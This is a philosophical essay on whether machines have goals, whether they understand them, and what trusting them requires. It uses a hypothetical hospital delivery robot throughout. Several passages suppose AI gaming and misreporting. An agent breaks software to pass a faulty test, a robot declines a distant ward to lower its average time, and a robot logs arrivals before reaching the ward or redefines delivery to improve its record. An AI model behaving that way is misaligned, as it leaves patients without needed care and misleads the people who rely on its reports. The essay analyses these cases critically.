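In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa accepts that an AI system can behave as if it were following a goal, and counts this as a minimal kind of agency. But she thinks the goal belongs to the people who designed and approved the system, and that the system itself can set only sub-goals. One of her examples is software that monitors people's mental health. When the signs are unclear, it may overestimate the risk that users will harm themselves. Nobody could explain why this makes sense from the workings of the software alone, without knowing that the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help.

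Popa is mainly concerned with responsibility. If a toy robot learns to race around a flat and injures a child, she does not want the makers to escape blame because the robot taught itself to do it. Von Glasersfeld makes a similar distinction without the moral concern. In his view, the user of a thermostat or an automatic pilot always sets its goal, while a prisoner planning an escape works out his own.

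Yet the origin of a goal does not determine who has it. A soldier can adopt a goal that a general chose. Popa allows that survival and reproduction are goals of animals, although no animal picked them. If evolution can give an animal a goal, it is not obvious why a designer cannot give one to a machine. Popa can answer that a designer, unlike evolution, can be blamed. That seems right, but it is less help in describing the recommender. If that system shifts people's opinions and its makers never wanted it to, calling the goal theirs would be a poor way to predict what the system will do next.

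### A thermostat, a chess program and a language-model agent

The accounts differ most clearly when applied to the same machines. Three useful examples are a thermostat, a chess program that searches ahead for the move leading to the best position, and a language-model agent that can run commands and read the results. Someone has asked the agent to work on a piece of software until it passes its tests.

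| Account | Thermostat | Chess program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback (Rosenblueth and colleagues) | Has a goal | Has one, if the opponent's moves count as feedback | Has a goal: it reruns the tests after each change |
| Prediction (Dennett) | Has one, but mentioning it adds little | Has a goal: to win | Has a goal, but more than one fits |
| Causal test (Kenton and colleagues) | Fails, unless its designers are included | Passes, if someone can tell it the new rules | Probably passes, if someone describes the change |
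| Human goals (Popa) | The user's goal | The programmers' goal | The developers' and user's goal, with its own sub-goals |

Chess fits the feedback account awkwardly, because there is no simple measure of how far a position is from checkmate, as there is of how far a room is from a set temperature. Chess raises a different problem for the causal test. If an engineer changes the program's table of legal moves so that knights move differently, the same search will start to choose different moves. One could describe this change as informing the program of a new rule or as building a slightly different program, and the result of the test depends on which description is used.

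This problem rarely arises with people because, as Kenton and colleagues note, we can tell them what has changed. We can now do the same with language models, which makes them closer to the pilot than to the torpedo in this respect. If someone tells a language model agent that the command it uses to save files now deletes them, it will usually use another command, even though its training is over.

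It is harder to tell which goal the agent has. An agent trying to make the tests pass would behave the same as one trying to make the software work, as long as the tests are right. If one test is wrong, the first agent would break the software to pass it, while the second would report the bad test. This is similar to the example of the lamp and the thermostat, except that nobody can read the agent's goal off a dial.

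Philosophers writing about language models often ask for more than this. People converse for reasons, and Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, asks what reasons, if any, lie behind a model's replies. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for beliefs, desires and intentions by examining a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have no literal meaning because they would require certain intentions that a model cannot plausibly have. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that a model's text can inherit its meaning from human writers, but they think this view is harder to defend when models refer to something new.

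Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that nothing the agent writes means anything, that doesn't settle whether it has a goal. It may still rerun the tests and change the software until they pass.

### Objectives and intended purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 separates a system's goals from its intended purpose. It defines an AI system partly by the "explicit or implicit objectives" for which the system works out its outputs. It defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions set out in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. One of the Act's recitals notes that the two may differ.

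In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on this definition, which treat objectives as internal to the system and the intended purpose as external. A developer may write an objective into the system explicitly, for example as a quantity to maximise. An implicit objective is one that people infer from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. In the guidelines' example, a company's virtual assistant might have the objectives of answering questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures, while its intended purpose might be to help a particular department with its work.

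Inferring an implicit objective from behaviour is close to what Dennett recommends, and it has the same weakness, because two objectives can fit everything anyone has seen a system do. The Act relies more heavily on the intended purpose, which largely determines whether a system counts as high-risk. That makes sense for assigning duties, because a provider can state a purpose in advance. But a provider could state it honestly and still not know what the system's behaviour is directed at.

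### Goals without understanding

On most of these accounts, a machine can have a goal without understanding it. A thermostat corrects its reading without a concept of temperature. Dennett would credit it with a goal and a simple belief about the room, but only because this helps to predict its behavior, so having the belief requires nothing more of the thermostat. The causal test requires a system to detect that its actions have new effects, but the thermostat that tries its switch both ways can do that. Bedau's appeal to value need not require understanding either, since kidneys can benefit an animal that doesn't know it has them.

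Taylor resisted this conclusion. He held that purposeful behaviour needs a desire and a belief, but he understood both broadly. If a chair collapses under a man, we can say that he believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Von Glasersfeld quotes a stricter requirement from the philosopher Gertrudis van de Vijver, that a genuinely purposive system must construct the representation of its purpose for itself. Popa also reserves the more advanced kinds of agency for those who pursue their own goals.

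On these views, the thermostat doesn't have a goal, and perhaps the language-model agent doesn't either. But none of them clearly requires a machine to understand why anybody would want its goal. A soldier ordered to hold a bridge can picture exactly what success would look like, and want it badly, without knowing what the bridge is for.

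## What understanding a goal would consist in

The soldier at the bridge understands the order in one way and not in another, so "Does it understand its goal?" may not have a yes-or-no answer, for soldiers or for machines. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) makes such questions more precise by treating understanding as a relation between a system, S, and a target, T. Before people can say whether S understands T, they have to specify S, T and what they mean by "understand".

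People who ask whether a system S understands something T often leave both vague. Someone who asks whether language models understand language might mean the meanings of words or the grammar of English, and a model could understand one better than the other. The system might be language models in general, one trained model, that model with access to the internet, or the model together with the person who writes its prompts. The choice of S would have mattered at Taum Sauk, where the controller did not understand the danger at all, but the controller and the staff, taken as one system, understood it to some extent.

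### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues compare two imaginary systems that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. LOOK-UP reads its answers from a table of past observations. EQUATION uses a formula from Newtonian physics:

d = ½gt²

Here d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. For a fall of 2 seconds, EQUATION gives 19.6 metres. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula leaves out air resistance, which affected the falls in the table.

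Two imaginary scientists accept these scores but disagree about which system has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark thinks performance is at least part of understanding, and so picks LOOK-UP. Dr Decode thinks performance is only evidence of understanding, and picks EQUATION because its formula captures how distance depends on time.

On a model-based account such as Dr Decode's, understanding consists in what a system has inside it, such as a representation of how the parts of T depend on each other. It is hard to decide which internal properties count, and then to find them. Researchers who examined a model trained on legal moves in the board game Othello found that it had recovered the state of the board. But another model, trained on taxi routes, predicted routes well even though the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. A system may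 also have an internal model that doesn't guide its behaviour. If someone kept misapplying Newton's law of gravitation, we would hesitate to say they understood it, even if a scan showed that their brain encoded the law.

On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do. Defenders of this account can prefer EQUATION too, although the account may seem to favour LOOK-UP, because the ability that interests people is usually wider than any one test. If LOOK-UP's table covers only whole seconds, it has no answer for 2.5 seconds, whereas EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. However, no finite set of answers settles which ability a system has. EQUATION's success with falls in a vacuum might show some understanding of falling objects in general, or only of medium-sized objects in a vacuum. Scores also become poor evidence once developers optimise a system for the test.

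These objections bring the two accounts closer together. There is good reason to look inside a system to find out how far its abilities extend, and to test those abilities to find out whether its internal model affects its behavior. Chen and colleagues don't choose between the accounts, and they allow hybrids.

Either account can also include a requirement about the system's causal history. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient named Alex from their conversations. Another Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that talking to her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone who thinks the therapist understands only the first Alex is judging it by its history.

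Another possible requirement is conscious experience. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is probably means that the girl hasn't felt it, even if she can define the word. Chen and colleagues point out that there is no widely accepted way to measure experience. They also suggest that experience may cause understanding without being part of it. Perhaps people must feel love to form an accurate idea of it, but their understanding would then consist in the idea.

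### Four abilities and a delivery robot

Chen and colleagues discuss targets such as language, falling objects and anxiety. They do not discuss the case where T is the system's own goal, but one can ask the same questions about it. Suppose a hospital buys a robot to carry medicines from its pharmacy to its wards, and tells it to minimise delivery time. The software measures this as the average time between a request and the robot's arrival at the ward. The hospital wants patients to get their medicines when they need them.

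Understanding this goal might involve at least four abilities:

- recognising whether the robot has met the goal
- predicting what would serve the goal in new conditions
- saying why anyone wants it
- noticing when its stated form misses what people wanted

In *Machine understanding*, Chen and colleagues mention some abilities similar to those listed here, which philosophers have linked to understanding in general, such as recognising instances, making predictions and judging explanations, but the list itself does not come from their paper. Unlike a falling object, a goal is usually something somebody wants, so understanding it may mean understanding something about that person. A machine could have some of these abilities and lack others. Sloman (1985), in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, argued that even ordinary computers show a significant part of what makes up human understanding,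 and that disputes about whether they *really* understand are disputes about definitions.

A robot never finishes minimising delivery time, so recognising this goal means being able to tell which of two deliveries went better and whether a quicker one was possible. A tester could give the robot records of past deliveries to rank, including some in which the usual signs mislead. In one, the robot's timer stopped at 4 minutes when the battery failed in a lift, but the ward's door log shows that the robot arrived 9 minutes after the request. A robot that ranks this as a 4-minute delivery can recognise a low timer reading but not a fast delivery.

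To test prediction, the tester closes the east lift, which is on the robot's usual 4-minute route. Using the west lift instead adds 90 metres, or a minute and a half at one metre per second, and about 2 minutes of waiting, for a total of 7.5 minutes. The ramp adds 240 metres, for a total of 8 minutes. The west lift is therefore faster, except at visiting time, when the wait there grows to 3 minutes and the ramp is faster. The robot has to give its estimates before it sets off. It can calculate them if it has a map, its own speed and the waiting times. If it has only a table of its usual journey times, then, like LOOK-UP, it can't give an estimate for a route it has never used.

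A good test of whether the robot can say why the hospital wants fast deliveries would use questions whose answers depend on the reason. Which delay would matter more, one to an antibiotic for a patient with a blood infection or one to a month's supply of vitamin tablets for a cupboard? Would speed still matter if the ward had just moved all its patients out? The robot couldn't answer these from its stated goal, which counts a minute's delay the same in every case. Asking it directly why the hospital wants fast deliveries would be a poor test, because a programmer could have stored the sentence "Patients need their medicines on time."

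Reasons also have further reasons. The hospital wants quick deliveries so that patients get their doses on time, and it wants doses on time so that patients recover. A nurse may know that the antibiotic is urgent without knowing how it kills bacteria. The reasons have no natural stopping point, so the ability to follow them must come in degrees, as Chen and colleagues say understanding does in general. In practice, the robot presumably needs to follow them only as far as they would affect its choices.

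Whether the robot's answer is right also depends on facts outside it. Suppose two hospitals use identical robots. One wants speed for its patients' sake, and the other wants it because it rents the robot by the minute. If both robots answer "for the patients", one of them is wrong, even though the two machines are the same inside. A requirement about causal history therefore seems more reasonable here than it does for falling objects, because what somebody wanted is a fact about that person, and the robot must have learned it somehow.

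The test for noticing a gap between the stated goal and what people wanted has to include cases with and without such a gap. The tester might prepare twenty situations, ten in which the fastest delivery is also what the hospital would want and ten in which it is not, for example because the fastest route goes through an isolation ward. The robot has to raise an alarm in only the second ten. The tester must count false alarms as well as missed cases, because a robot that always raised an alarm would catch every bad case. The designers must not have seen the situations beforehand, or they could give the robot a list of exceptions, which would be another look-up table.

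People can have either of the last two abilities without the other. The manager who wrote the target could explain why the hospital wants quick deliveries without having noticed that the target rewards a robot for leaving medicines at an empty desk. A porter who has heard nurses complain about medicines left on empty desks might notice the problem at once without knowing why those medicines are urgent.

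### A robot that passes half the tests

We can fairly easily describe a robot that can recognise and predict but has neither of the other abilities. It has a map of the hospital, up-to-date waiting times for the lifts and a record of arrivals from the ward doors. It predicts the average delivery time for each possible plan and chooses the plan with the lowest. It would rank the records correctly, including the one with the stopped timer, and switch to the ramp at visiting time.

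Now suppose that the robot may decline requests, and that ten come in. Nine are for nearby wards and would take 3 minutes each, and one is for a distant ward and would take 13. If it accepts them all, its average is:

(9 × 3 + 13) ÷ 10 = 4 minutes

If the robot declines the distant ward, its average is 3 minutes, so it declines, and a patient there waits for a medicine that isn't coming. The robot predicted the improvement exactly and can recognise that it happened. But it has no information about patients or what medicines do, so it can't work out that the antibiotic matters more than the vitamins. It also has no reason to raise an alarm about the distant ward, because the plan is better by its only measure.

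An engineer could fix this by counting every declined request as a delivery of 60 minutes. Declining the distant ward would then give an average of 8.7 minutes, so the robot would go there. But the engineer noticed the gap, and the robot would understand no better than before why anyone wanted the medicine. It would still leave medicines at empty desks.

One could object that this robot understands its goal perfectly well but doesn't understand the hospital. A chess player can understand checkmate without knowing why anyone wants to win at chess. Chen and colleagues would probably suggest stating T more narrowly. The robot understands "minimise average delivery time", but not what the hospital hoped to get by giving it that goal. This seems fair, and it means the disagreement is partly about words. But if understanding a goal requires no more than this, telling a patient on the distant ward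 that the robot understands its goal is much less reassuring.

### Whether understanding requires caring

A language model in charge of the robot could probably explain why the antibiotic matters more than the vitamins, and it might notice the problem with the distant ward. Even if it passed all four tests, the philosopher John Haugeland would have denied that it understood anything. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, revisits a 1979 essay in which Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn."

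*The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, recounts Haugeland's example of a friend who kept a white rat as a pet. A dog frightened the rat, which ran so far up her trouser leg that she had to let down her jeans, "very sheepishly", to get it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", which suggest being simple, stupid or bashful, and only a translator who sees that the incident was embarrassing will choose the right one. Haugeland concluded that understanding the story requires a sense of self that embarrassment can threaten.

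That last step is doubtful. A translator has to know that the woman was embarrassed, but someone who had never felt embarrassment might still learn when other people feel it and which word they use for it. Lemelin accepts that today's language models appear to meet Haugeland's other conditions for understanding language. One of these is using common sense, for example to work out that "it" in "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet" means the raincoat.

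But Lemelin thinks that this leaves Haugeland's main claim standing. If a model doesn't care about anything, it isn't reading the text it handles. On this view, nothing can show up as a thing to understand without caring, so engineers could not start with a machine that understands a little and then add caring. A biologist, for example, attends to the details of a dividing cell because getting them right matters to who she is. Lemelin would presumably object to Chen and colleagues treating experience as an optional addition to a model or an ability. The drawback of his position is that no test of what a machine can do with a text would count in favour of its understanding unless the test also showed that the machine cared.

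Haugeland gave a better argument in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis. A claim can be about something only if it can be wrong about that thing. Scientists make this possible by putting their theories at risk from observations, but the risk is real only if they mind when a theory and an observation conflict. Haugeland says that someone who didn't mind could not be a scientist, and that a scientist must sometimes be prepared to give up a whole theory.

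Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that a calculator's symbols get their meaning from people, later drew a related distinction between "reckoning" and "judgment". His 2019 talk *Reckoning and Judgment* defines reckoning as the kind of calculation at which computers excel, and judgment as dispassionate, deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". He argued that nothing in AI as then conceived came close to judgment. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes at length from his book on the subject. In Smith's account, a system with judgment knows the difference between appearance and reality, and when its representations do not match the world, it lets the world take precedence.

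Smith gives the example of a computer told to copy a file to the USB stick in its drive. Just before it does, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick, and Smith says it couldn't have told the difference, because it cannot distinguish a particular stick from "whatever is in the drive". The delivery robot is in the same position if somebody swaps the box in its drawer. A barcode scanner would catch a careless swap, but not one by a trickster who had copied the label. A nurse might not catch that either, but if someone told her, she would understand that there were two boxes and that she had the wrong one. It is harder to say whether a language model could understand this in Smith's sense, since someone could tell it about the swap too.

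Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, finds Smith's idea of judgment highly idealised and doubts that it has such clear implications for where people should use AI. Keer also had trouble defining the idea, because Smith sometimes means a specific ability to keep track of objects and sometimes something closer to wisdom or virtue. The first seems much easier to test.

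A more basic reply to both philosophers is that they treat knowing a goal and valuing it as the same thing. A porters' union representative who wants the hospital to get rid of the robot may know better than anyone what the robot's target is for and where it goes wrong, since she has been collecting examples. She would pass all four tests without wanting the robot to succeed. *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025), an obituary in The New York Times, quotes Boden as saying that a computer's "goals" are "empty of feeling". She was explaining why robots would not want to take over society. Her point is about what robots want, and a machine with no desires could still predict what would serve a goal.

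Haugeland and Smith can answer that the union representative cares about the porters, and that she cares whether her examples are accurate because the managers will check them. Smith explicitly rejects the idea that all commitment comes from emotion and none from reason itself. So the example shows that somebody can understand a goal without valuing it, but not that they could understand it without caring about anything, including whether they were right.

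Caring about being right is the most plausible of these requirements, but it is not clear how much feeling it involves. A robot might compare its map with what its sensors detect, correct the map when they disagree, and ask for help when it can't tell which is wrong. This would be much of what Smith asks for when he says that the world must take precedence. If he says that the robot still doesn't care about being right, he needs to explain what it would therefore fail to understand. The suggestion that Chen and colleagues make about love may apply here as well. Caring could lead people to check their beliefs and notice their mistakes without being part of what they then understand.

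In *Giving a Damn*, a review of essays on Haugeland, Pedersen writes that Haugeland came to describe understanding as noticing or tracking a pattern and appreciating that it is possible or necessary in a way that similar patterns would not be. EQUATION partly meets this description because its formula rules out a fall of 40 metres in 2 seconds from rest, whereas LOOK-UP would repeat that figure if someone typed it into the table. But for Haugeland, taking something as a law also means insisting that observations fit it and looking for the fault when they do not, which EQUATION does not do.

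In the same collection, the philosopher Bennett Helm objects that even full commitment is not enough if it is private. Somebody could make up new rules for chess, commit to them completely and claim never to have made an illegal move. Similarly, a robot could come to count a delivery as complete when it left the pharmacy, commit fully to that standard and record excellent delivery times. Helm's remedy is that people must be answerable to one another, which for the robot would mean that the nurses could tell it that it was wrong about what a delivery is.

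Haugeland was confident that computers could not take responsibility, though a writer in Epoché Magazine (2023) thinks that, with enough time, people might make computers that give a damn. In the interview, Haugeland said responsibility includes being able to tell what one has been told to do from what one ought to do. Part of this is close to noticing that a stated goal misses what people wanted, which a machine could show in a test. The rest is deciding where one stands. A robot that messaged the pharmacist about the distant ward and then waited for instructions would have noticed the problem but left the decision to somebody else.

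## What trust requires of the thing trusted

A pharmacist who sends an antibiotic to a distant ward by robot relies on the robot to arrive. It is less clear whether the pharmacist also trusts the robot, or what would make it trustworthy. A good delivery record might be enough if trust is only a kind of reliance, but if trust also involves motives, the robot may have to understand what the pharmacist wants.

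### Betrayal and disappointment

In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance on the grounds that a friend can betray someone's trust, whereas a thing that people merely rely on can only disappoint them. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical literature, gives the example of a car that won't start. Its owner may be disappointed, but it would be inappropriate to demand an apology from the car.

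The distinction also applies between people. Katherine Hawley imagined a colleague, John, who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues may come to rely on this and be disappointed if one day he brings none, but he wouldn't have betrayed anybody. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, explain this by separating two kinds of expectation. The colleagues are entitled to predict that John will bring sandwiches, but not to hold him to it. If he had agreed to bring lunch on Fridays, they would be entitled to do both.

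Most philosophers therefore treat trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". Those who say that nobody can trust a machine usually think this factor is a motive or a moral responsibility, which machines lack. Durán and Pozzi sort the replies into four groups:

- Some writers credit machines with a minimal kind of agency. Starke and colleagues compare them to the Berlin key, which people cannot take out of the lock without locking the door.
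- Ferrario and colleagues say that people trust a machine, in the simplest sense, when they rely on it without continuing to check it.
- Philip Nickel says that people trust a machine when they give it some of their own authority to decide. Its designers then have the duty to make it work as it should.
- Margit Sutrop says that trust in a machine is really trust in the people who make and use it.

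None of these requires a machine to understand its goal. If a key can be an agent in the first sense, that kind of agency clearly involves no understanding.

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property that makes the attitude appropriate. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualifications, and her patients presumably trusted her, but she was not trustworthy. Conversely, Kelp and Simion imagine a trustworthy person whom a joker has surrounded with evidence of dishonesty, so that other people have good reason not to trust this person. So even if understanding its goals made a machine trustworthy, people would still need evidence of that understanding.

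### Trusting something for the sake of a goal

In *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Melvin Chen (2021) describes trust as a four-place relation. A trusts B to do φ, where a goal, G, makes φ desirable. For example, a nurse (A) trusts a robot (B) to bring an antibiotic (φ) so that a patient recovers (G).

G is the nurse's goal, not the robot's. Chen says the truster cares about G, and the four-place relation doesn't require the robot to have any concept of it. The robot's behaviour is directed at keeping its average delivery time low. A finance manager might trust the same robot to make the same delivery to save on porters' wages, which is a third goal. When the robot declined to deliver to the distant ward to improve its average, it served its own goal and perhaps the manager's, but not the nurse's.

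This makes "Must the machine understand its goal?" ambiguous, because the goal that matters to the nurse's trust is her own. How much of her goal the robot needs to understand depends on φ. It may need to know nothing about patients if she trusts it only to reach her desk within ten minutes, but it probably has to know a good deal if she trusts it to make sure the ward has what it needs.

The simplest condition that Chen discusses uses only probability. Let m be the probability that A gives to B's doing φ, and let n be the lowest probability that A would accept. Then A trusts B if:

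m ≥ n

Suppose the nurse thinks the robot has a 95% chance of arriving in time. If she requires 90% for vitamins and 99% for an antibiotic, she trusts it only with the vitamins. Her goal affects how high she sets the threshold, but the robot doesn't have to know why. Many philosophers reply that this is only reliance with a numerical threshold, and they add a condition about what the person trusting may expect of the one trusted, or about the goodwill of the one trusted.

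### Accounts based on motive

For Baier, trustworthy people meet their commitments out of goodwill towards those who trust them. Karen Jones similarly says that when we trust people, we expect that they will be moved to act by the thought that we are counting on them. Russell Hardin also looks to motives, but focuses on interests. *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) summarises his view as requiring the trusted person's interests to include the truster's.

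These conditions require different amounts of understanding. A friend who keeps a secret out of goodwill has to know what would reveal it, but not why it matters. Hardin's condition seems to require more, since it is hard to take up someone's interests without some idea of what they are. A robot that made the nurse's interests its own would have to know, at least roughly, that she wanted the patient to recover. Durán and Pozzi add that accounts based on goodwill or moral duty require the trusted party to be aware that someone trusts it. A machine could have all four abilities that might make up understanding a goal and still lack this awareness.

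Chen looks for a way to give machines something similar, which he calls trust-responsiveness. This is a disposition to treat someone's counting on you as a reason to do what they are counting on you to do. He says it requires "a conscious awareness that one is being counted on". He suggests rewarding a learning system for earning its users' good opinion, since people are often reliable because they want others to think well of them.

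Chen rejects another method, giving machines faces that people find trustworthy, because it wouldn't make the machines more trustworthy. But rewarding a machine for people's good opinion of it could have the same fault. A robot that learned to please the nurses might start logging its arrival before it reached the ward. It would have learned something about what nurses like without adopting their goal.

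Simon Blackburn has argued that people often trust others without knowing much about their psychology, as long as they have the traits needed to do the job. Bus passengers, for example, don't ask whether the driver feels any goodwill towards them. A supporter of Baier could answer that the passengers assume a little goodwill, and would get off if they learned that the driver hated them. This is fair, but most of them would also get off if they learned that the brakes didn't work, so their leaving may show only that they no longer expect a safe journey.

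### Accounts based on commitment and function

Hawley's own account leaves motives out. She thinks trustworthy people avoid leaving commitments unfulfilled, which means not making commitments that exceed their competence. They need enough understanding to predict what they can do before they promise it, but they do not need to know why anyone wants it done. A courier can promise to deliver a sealed box by noon and keep the promise without knowing what is in it.

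Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, find two problems with the view that a machine is trustworthy if it keeps its commitments, where these come from its design rather than from promises. A cancer-detection program whose design overlooks simple tumours keeps every commitment in that design, but it is clearly less trustworthy than a program that finds them. And a self-driving car that never took anyone anywhere would never break a commitment.

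Simion and Kelp propose instead that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and that a machine's obligations come from its functions. They compare machines with hearts, which have the function of pumping blood because doing so benefited our ancestors, and this helps explain why hearts still exist. A heart therefore ought to work in a certain way, and this norm doesn't depend on any agreement.

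Machines can have functions that come from a history of success as well as functions their designers intended. When the two conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the history. Cancer-detection programs continue to exist because they find tumours, so one that overlooks simple tumours fails to meet its obligations even if it follows its design perfectly. This answer doesn't work for the first machine of a new kind, because it has no such history.

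On this account, a machine does not need to understand its goal any more than a heart does. But a machine's function might still oblige it to do something that involves understanding. Simion and Kelp say that a loan-scoring system may have an obligation to be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. By the same reasoning, a robot whose function is to keep wards supplied during emergencies might have an obligation to notice when its instructions no longer make sense.

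Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts the account for systems whose function is to represent something accurately, such as those that detect tumours or recognise faces. He thinks it faces a dilemma over systems with practical functions. YouTube's recommender, for example, has the function of keeping people watching, and researchers have found that it promotes conspiracy theories. If practical functions create the relevant obligations, the recommender could be maximally trustworthy as long as people kept watching, which Carter regards as absurd. If only representational functions create them, the account classifies the recommender as untrustworthy, but also far too many other systems, such as AlphaCode, a system for writing useful computer code.

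In their reply, Kelp and Simion accept that practical functions count and deny that the result is absurd. The recommender can be entirely trustworthy at keeping people watching without being trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories, which is not its function. Similarly, someone who promptly carries out a murder for the boss may be a trustworthy gang member. Moral rules apply to how people use the recommender, but they don't affect how trustworthy it is.

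This removes the contradiction, but it makes "trustworthy" much less informative to anyone who does not share the goal behind the function. An advertiser trusts the recommender to keep people watching for the sake of sales. A viewer who wants to learn about climate change has a different G, and knowing that the recommender serves the advertiser's goal very well won't help her.

Another difficulty comes from Kelp and Simion's answer to a different critic, Dong-yong Choi, who denied that having a function creates an obligation to fulfil it. They agree that a satnav nobody installs violates no obligation, because a device only has to fulfil its function when it is working normally in normal conditions. But loose sensor pipes were arguably not normal conditions for the controller at Taum Sauk. If so, the controller may have met all its obligations while the water went over the wall, and the account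 would give the people below no reason to call it untrustworthy.

### Accounts based on reliability

Durán has helped to develop computational reliabilism, which is an account of reliance, not of the extra factor. On this view, people can be justified in believing a system's output, even if they can't see how the system works, provided that it gives scientifically sound results more often than not. Evidence that it does so comes from technical tests, the scientific knowledge that went into the system, and debate among researchers about its results.

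A system from the company BenevolentAI identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug increased the risk of herpes infections in some patients, and the team that used the system advised caution for those patients. The system didn't have to understand what medicines are for, because people who did were checking its suggestions.

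A system can pass such tests and still miss one patient's cancer. Durán and Pozzi ask whether doctors would be entitled to keep relying on it because it would still be right more often than not. They also describe a program that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. They argue that a judge who sentenced people on that basis would violate their rights, however accurate the program was.

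Buechner (2025), in *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational for Human Agents Not to Trust Artificial Agents*, argues more generally against trusting a record alone. Suppose Jack has done a task every time Jill has asked, and she knows nothing else about him. He may have done it only because he felt like it, and next time he may not. A machine does not act on whims, but its good record can also be an accident. The delivery robot might have served every ward for a year because it could not decline a request. If an engineer then gave it that option, its record would be a poor guide to what it would do.

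A separate dispute concerns what the truster has to understand. According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Baron holds that people can appropriately trust a system nobody can explain if they have good inductive evidence, while Fan holds that the system's opacity rules this out. Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. If Baron is right, a doctor may trust a diagnostic system without understanding it, even if the system doesn't understand its goal.

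### Reporting how reliable an answer is

Dorsch and Deroy distinguish trust from reliability and argue that machines need only be reliable. They say an agent deserves moral trust only if it does the right thing for the right reasons, which no current machine can do. They also recommend calling a machine "trustworthy" only when the word means something more than "reliable".

Dorsch and Deroy's main example is a tool that helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen calls about possible mistreatment. It combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score. Above a certain score an investigation is mandatory, and otherwise a human screener decides. The screener must therefore know when to rely on the score. Dorsch and Deroy point out that replacing the tool with a person of perfect moral character would not solve this problem, since good people can also misjudge a case.

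Dorsch and Deroy argue that a second score, for the tool's confidence in the first, would help. A score of 18 out of 20 with 80 per cent confidence would give the screener a reason to rely on the tool, while the same score with 20 per cent confidence would be a reason to look further. The tool could also show what its confidence depends on, for instance that it would fall to 20 per cent without a parent's recent drug charges. They cite experiments in which confidence scores helped people judge when to rely on a system.

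One of the measures they suggest, the F1-score, would not do this job. It combines precision, the share of flagged cases that the tool was right to flag, with recall, the share of the cases it should have flagged that it did flag:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a tool flags 100 cases, 60 of them correctly, and misses another 20, its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 60/80, or 0.75. Its F1-score is about 0.67, and this stays the same whichever family the next call is about. The screener needs a separate estimate for each call. Dorsch and Deroy note that some common methods also provide this.

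Even a perfect estimate from the Allegheny tool would not show whether a child is in danger, which is what the screener wants to know. The tool predicts whether child welfare services will become involved with a family in the long run. Parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly, and the tool tends to raise its score with each report. Welfare services may well become more involved with such a family, so a confident prediction of involvement could be correct even when no child is at risk. The screener can allow for this because she knows what the score is for.

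Dorsch and Deroy also give an example where reliability is not enough. Someone might let their partner cut their hair even though the partner has never cut hair before. Moral trust takes the place of a record here, because the partner will be careful out of respect for the person's feelings. Dorsch and Deroy think a record needn't be missing for the machines they have in mind, which learn from data with known correct answers. Limiting their argument to these machines makes it stronger, but leaves out machines that have to do something new.

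### The argument from "I" and "me"

Buechner, who also developed Kripke's argument about the functions of machines, gives a reason to doubt that any machine could deserve trust in its own right. One can set it out like this:

1. To deserve trust with a task, an agent must know that it is responsible for the task.
2. It cannot know this without understanding the words "I" and "me".
3. Understanding those words requires direct acquaintance with one's own self.
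4. No artificial agent has a self, or could have one.
5. So no artificial agent can deserve trust in its own right.

A delivery robot might know that Robot 7 is responsible for the antibiotic, but on Buechner's view it could not know that *it* was Robot 7.

The second premise draws on the philosopher John Perry's story of a shopper who follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for whoever has the torn bag, which is in his own trolley. However fully the loudspeaker described the culprit, he would not stop and check his bag until he realised "That's me". The story shows that a description alone isn't enough to make someone act. But a robot doesn't have to start from a description. An engineer could connect a leak detector in the robot's drawer to its brakes, so that it would stop whenever it was leaking.

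Buechner replies that programmers can't foresee every such situation. A robot planning to move a table might have to consider how each object in the room could change. With 20 objects that have five features each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of features to check. This is a serious problem, but a robot that knew exactly who it was would also face it, because it couldn't work out which changes matter from understanding "I" alone.

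The third premise comes from Kripke, and Buechner adds that nobody yet has a detailed account of what understanding "I" involves, or an account of the self. Without these accounts, it is hard to assess the fourth premise, on which everything else depends. Buechner leaves the argument for that premise to a book that was forthcoming when the paper appeared.

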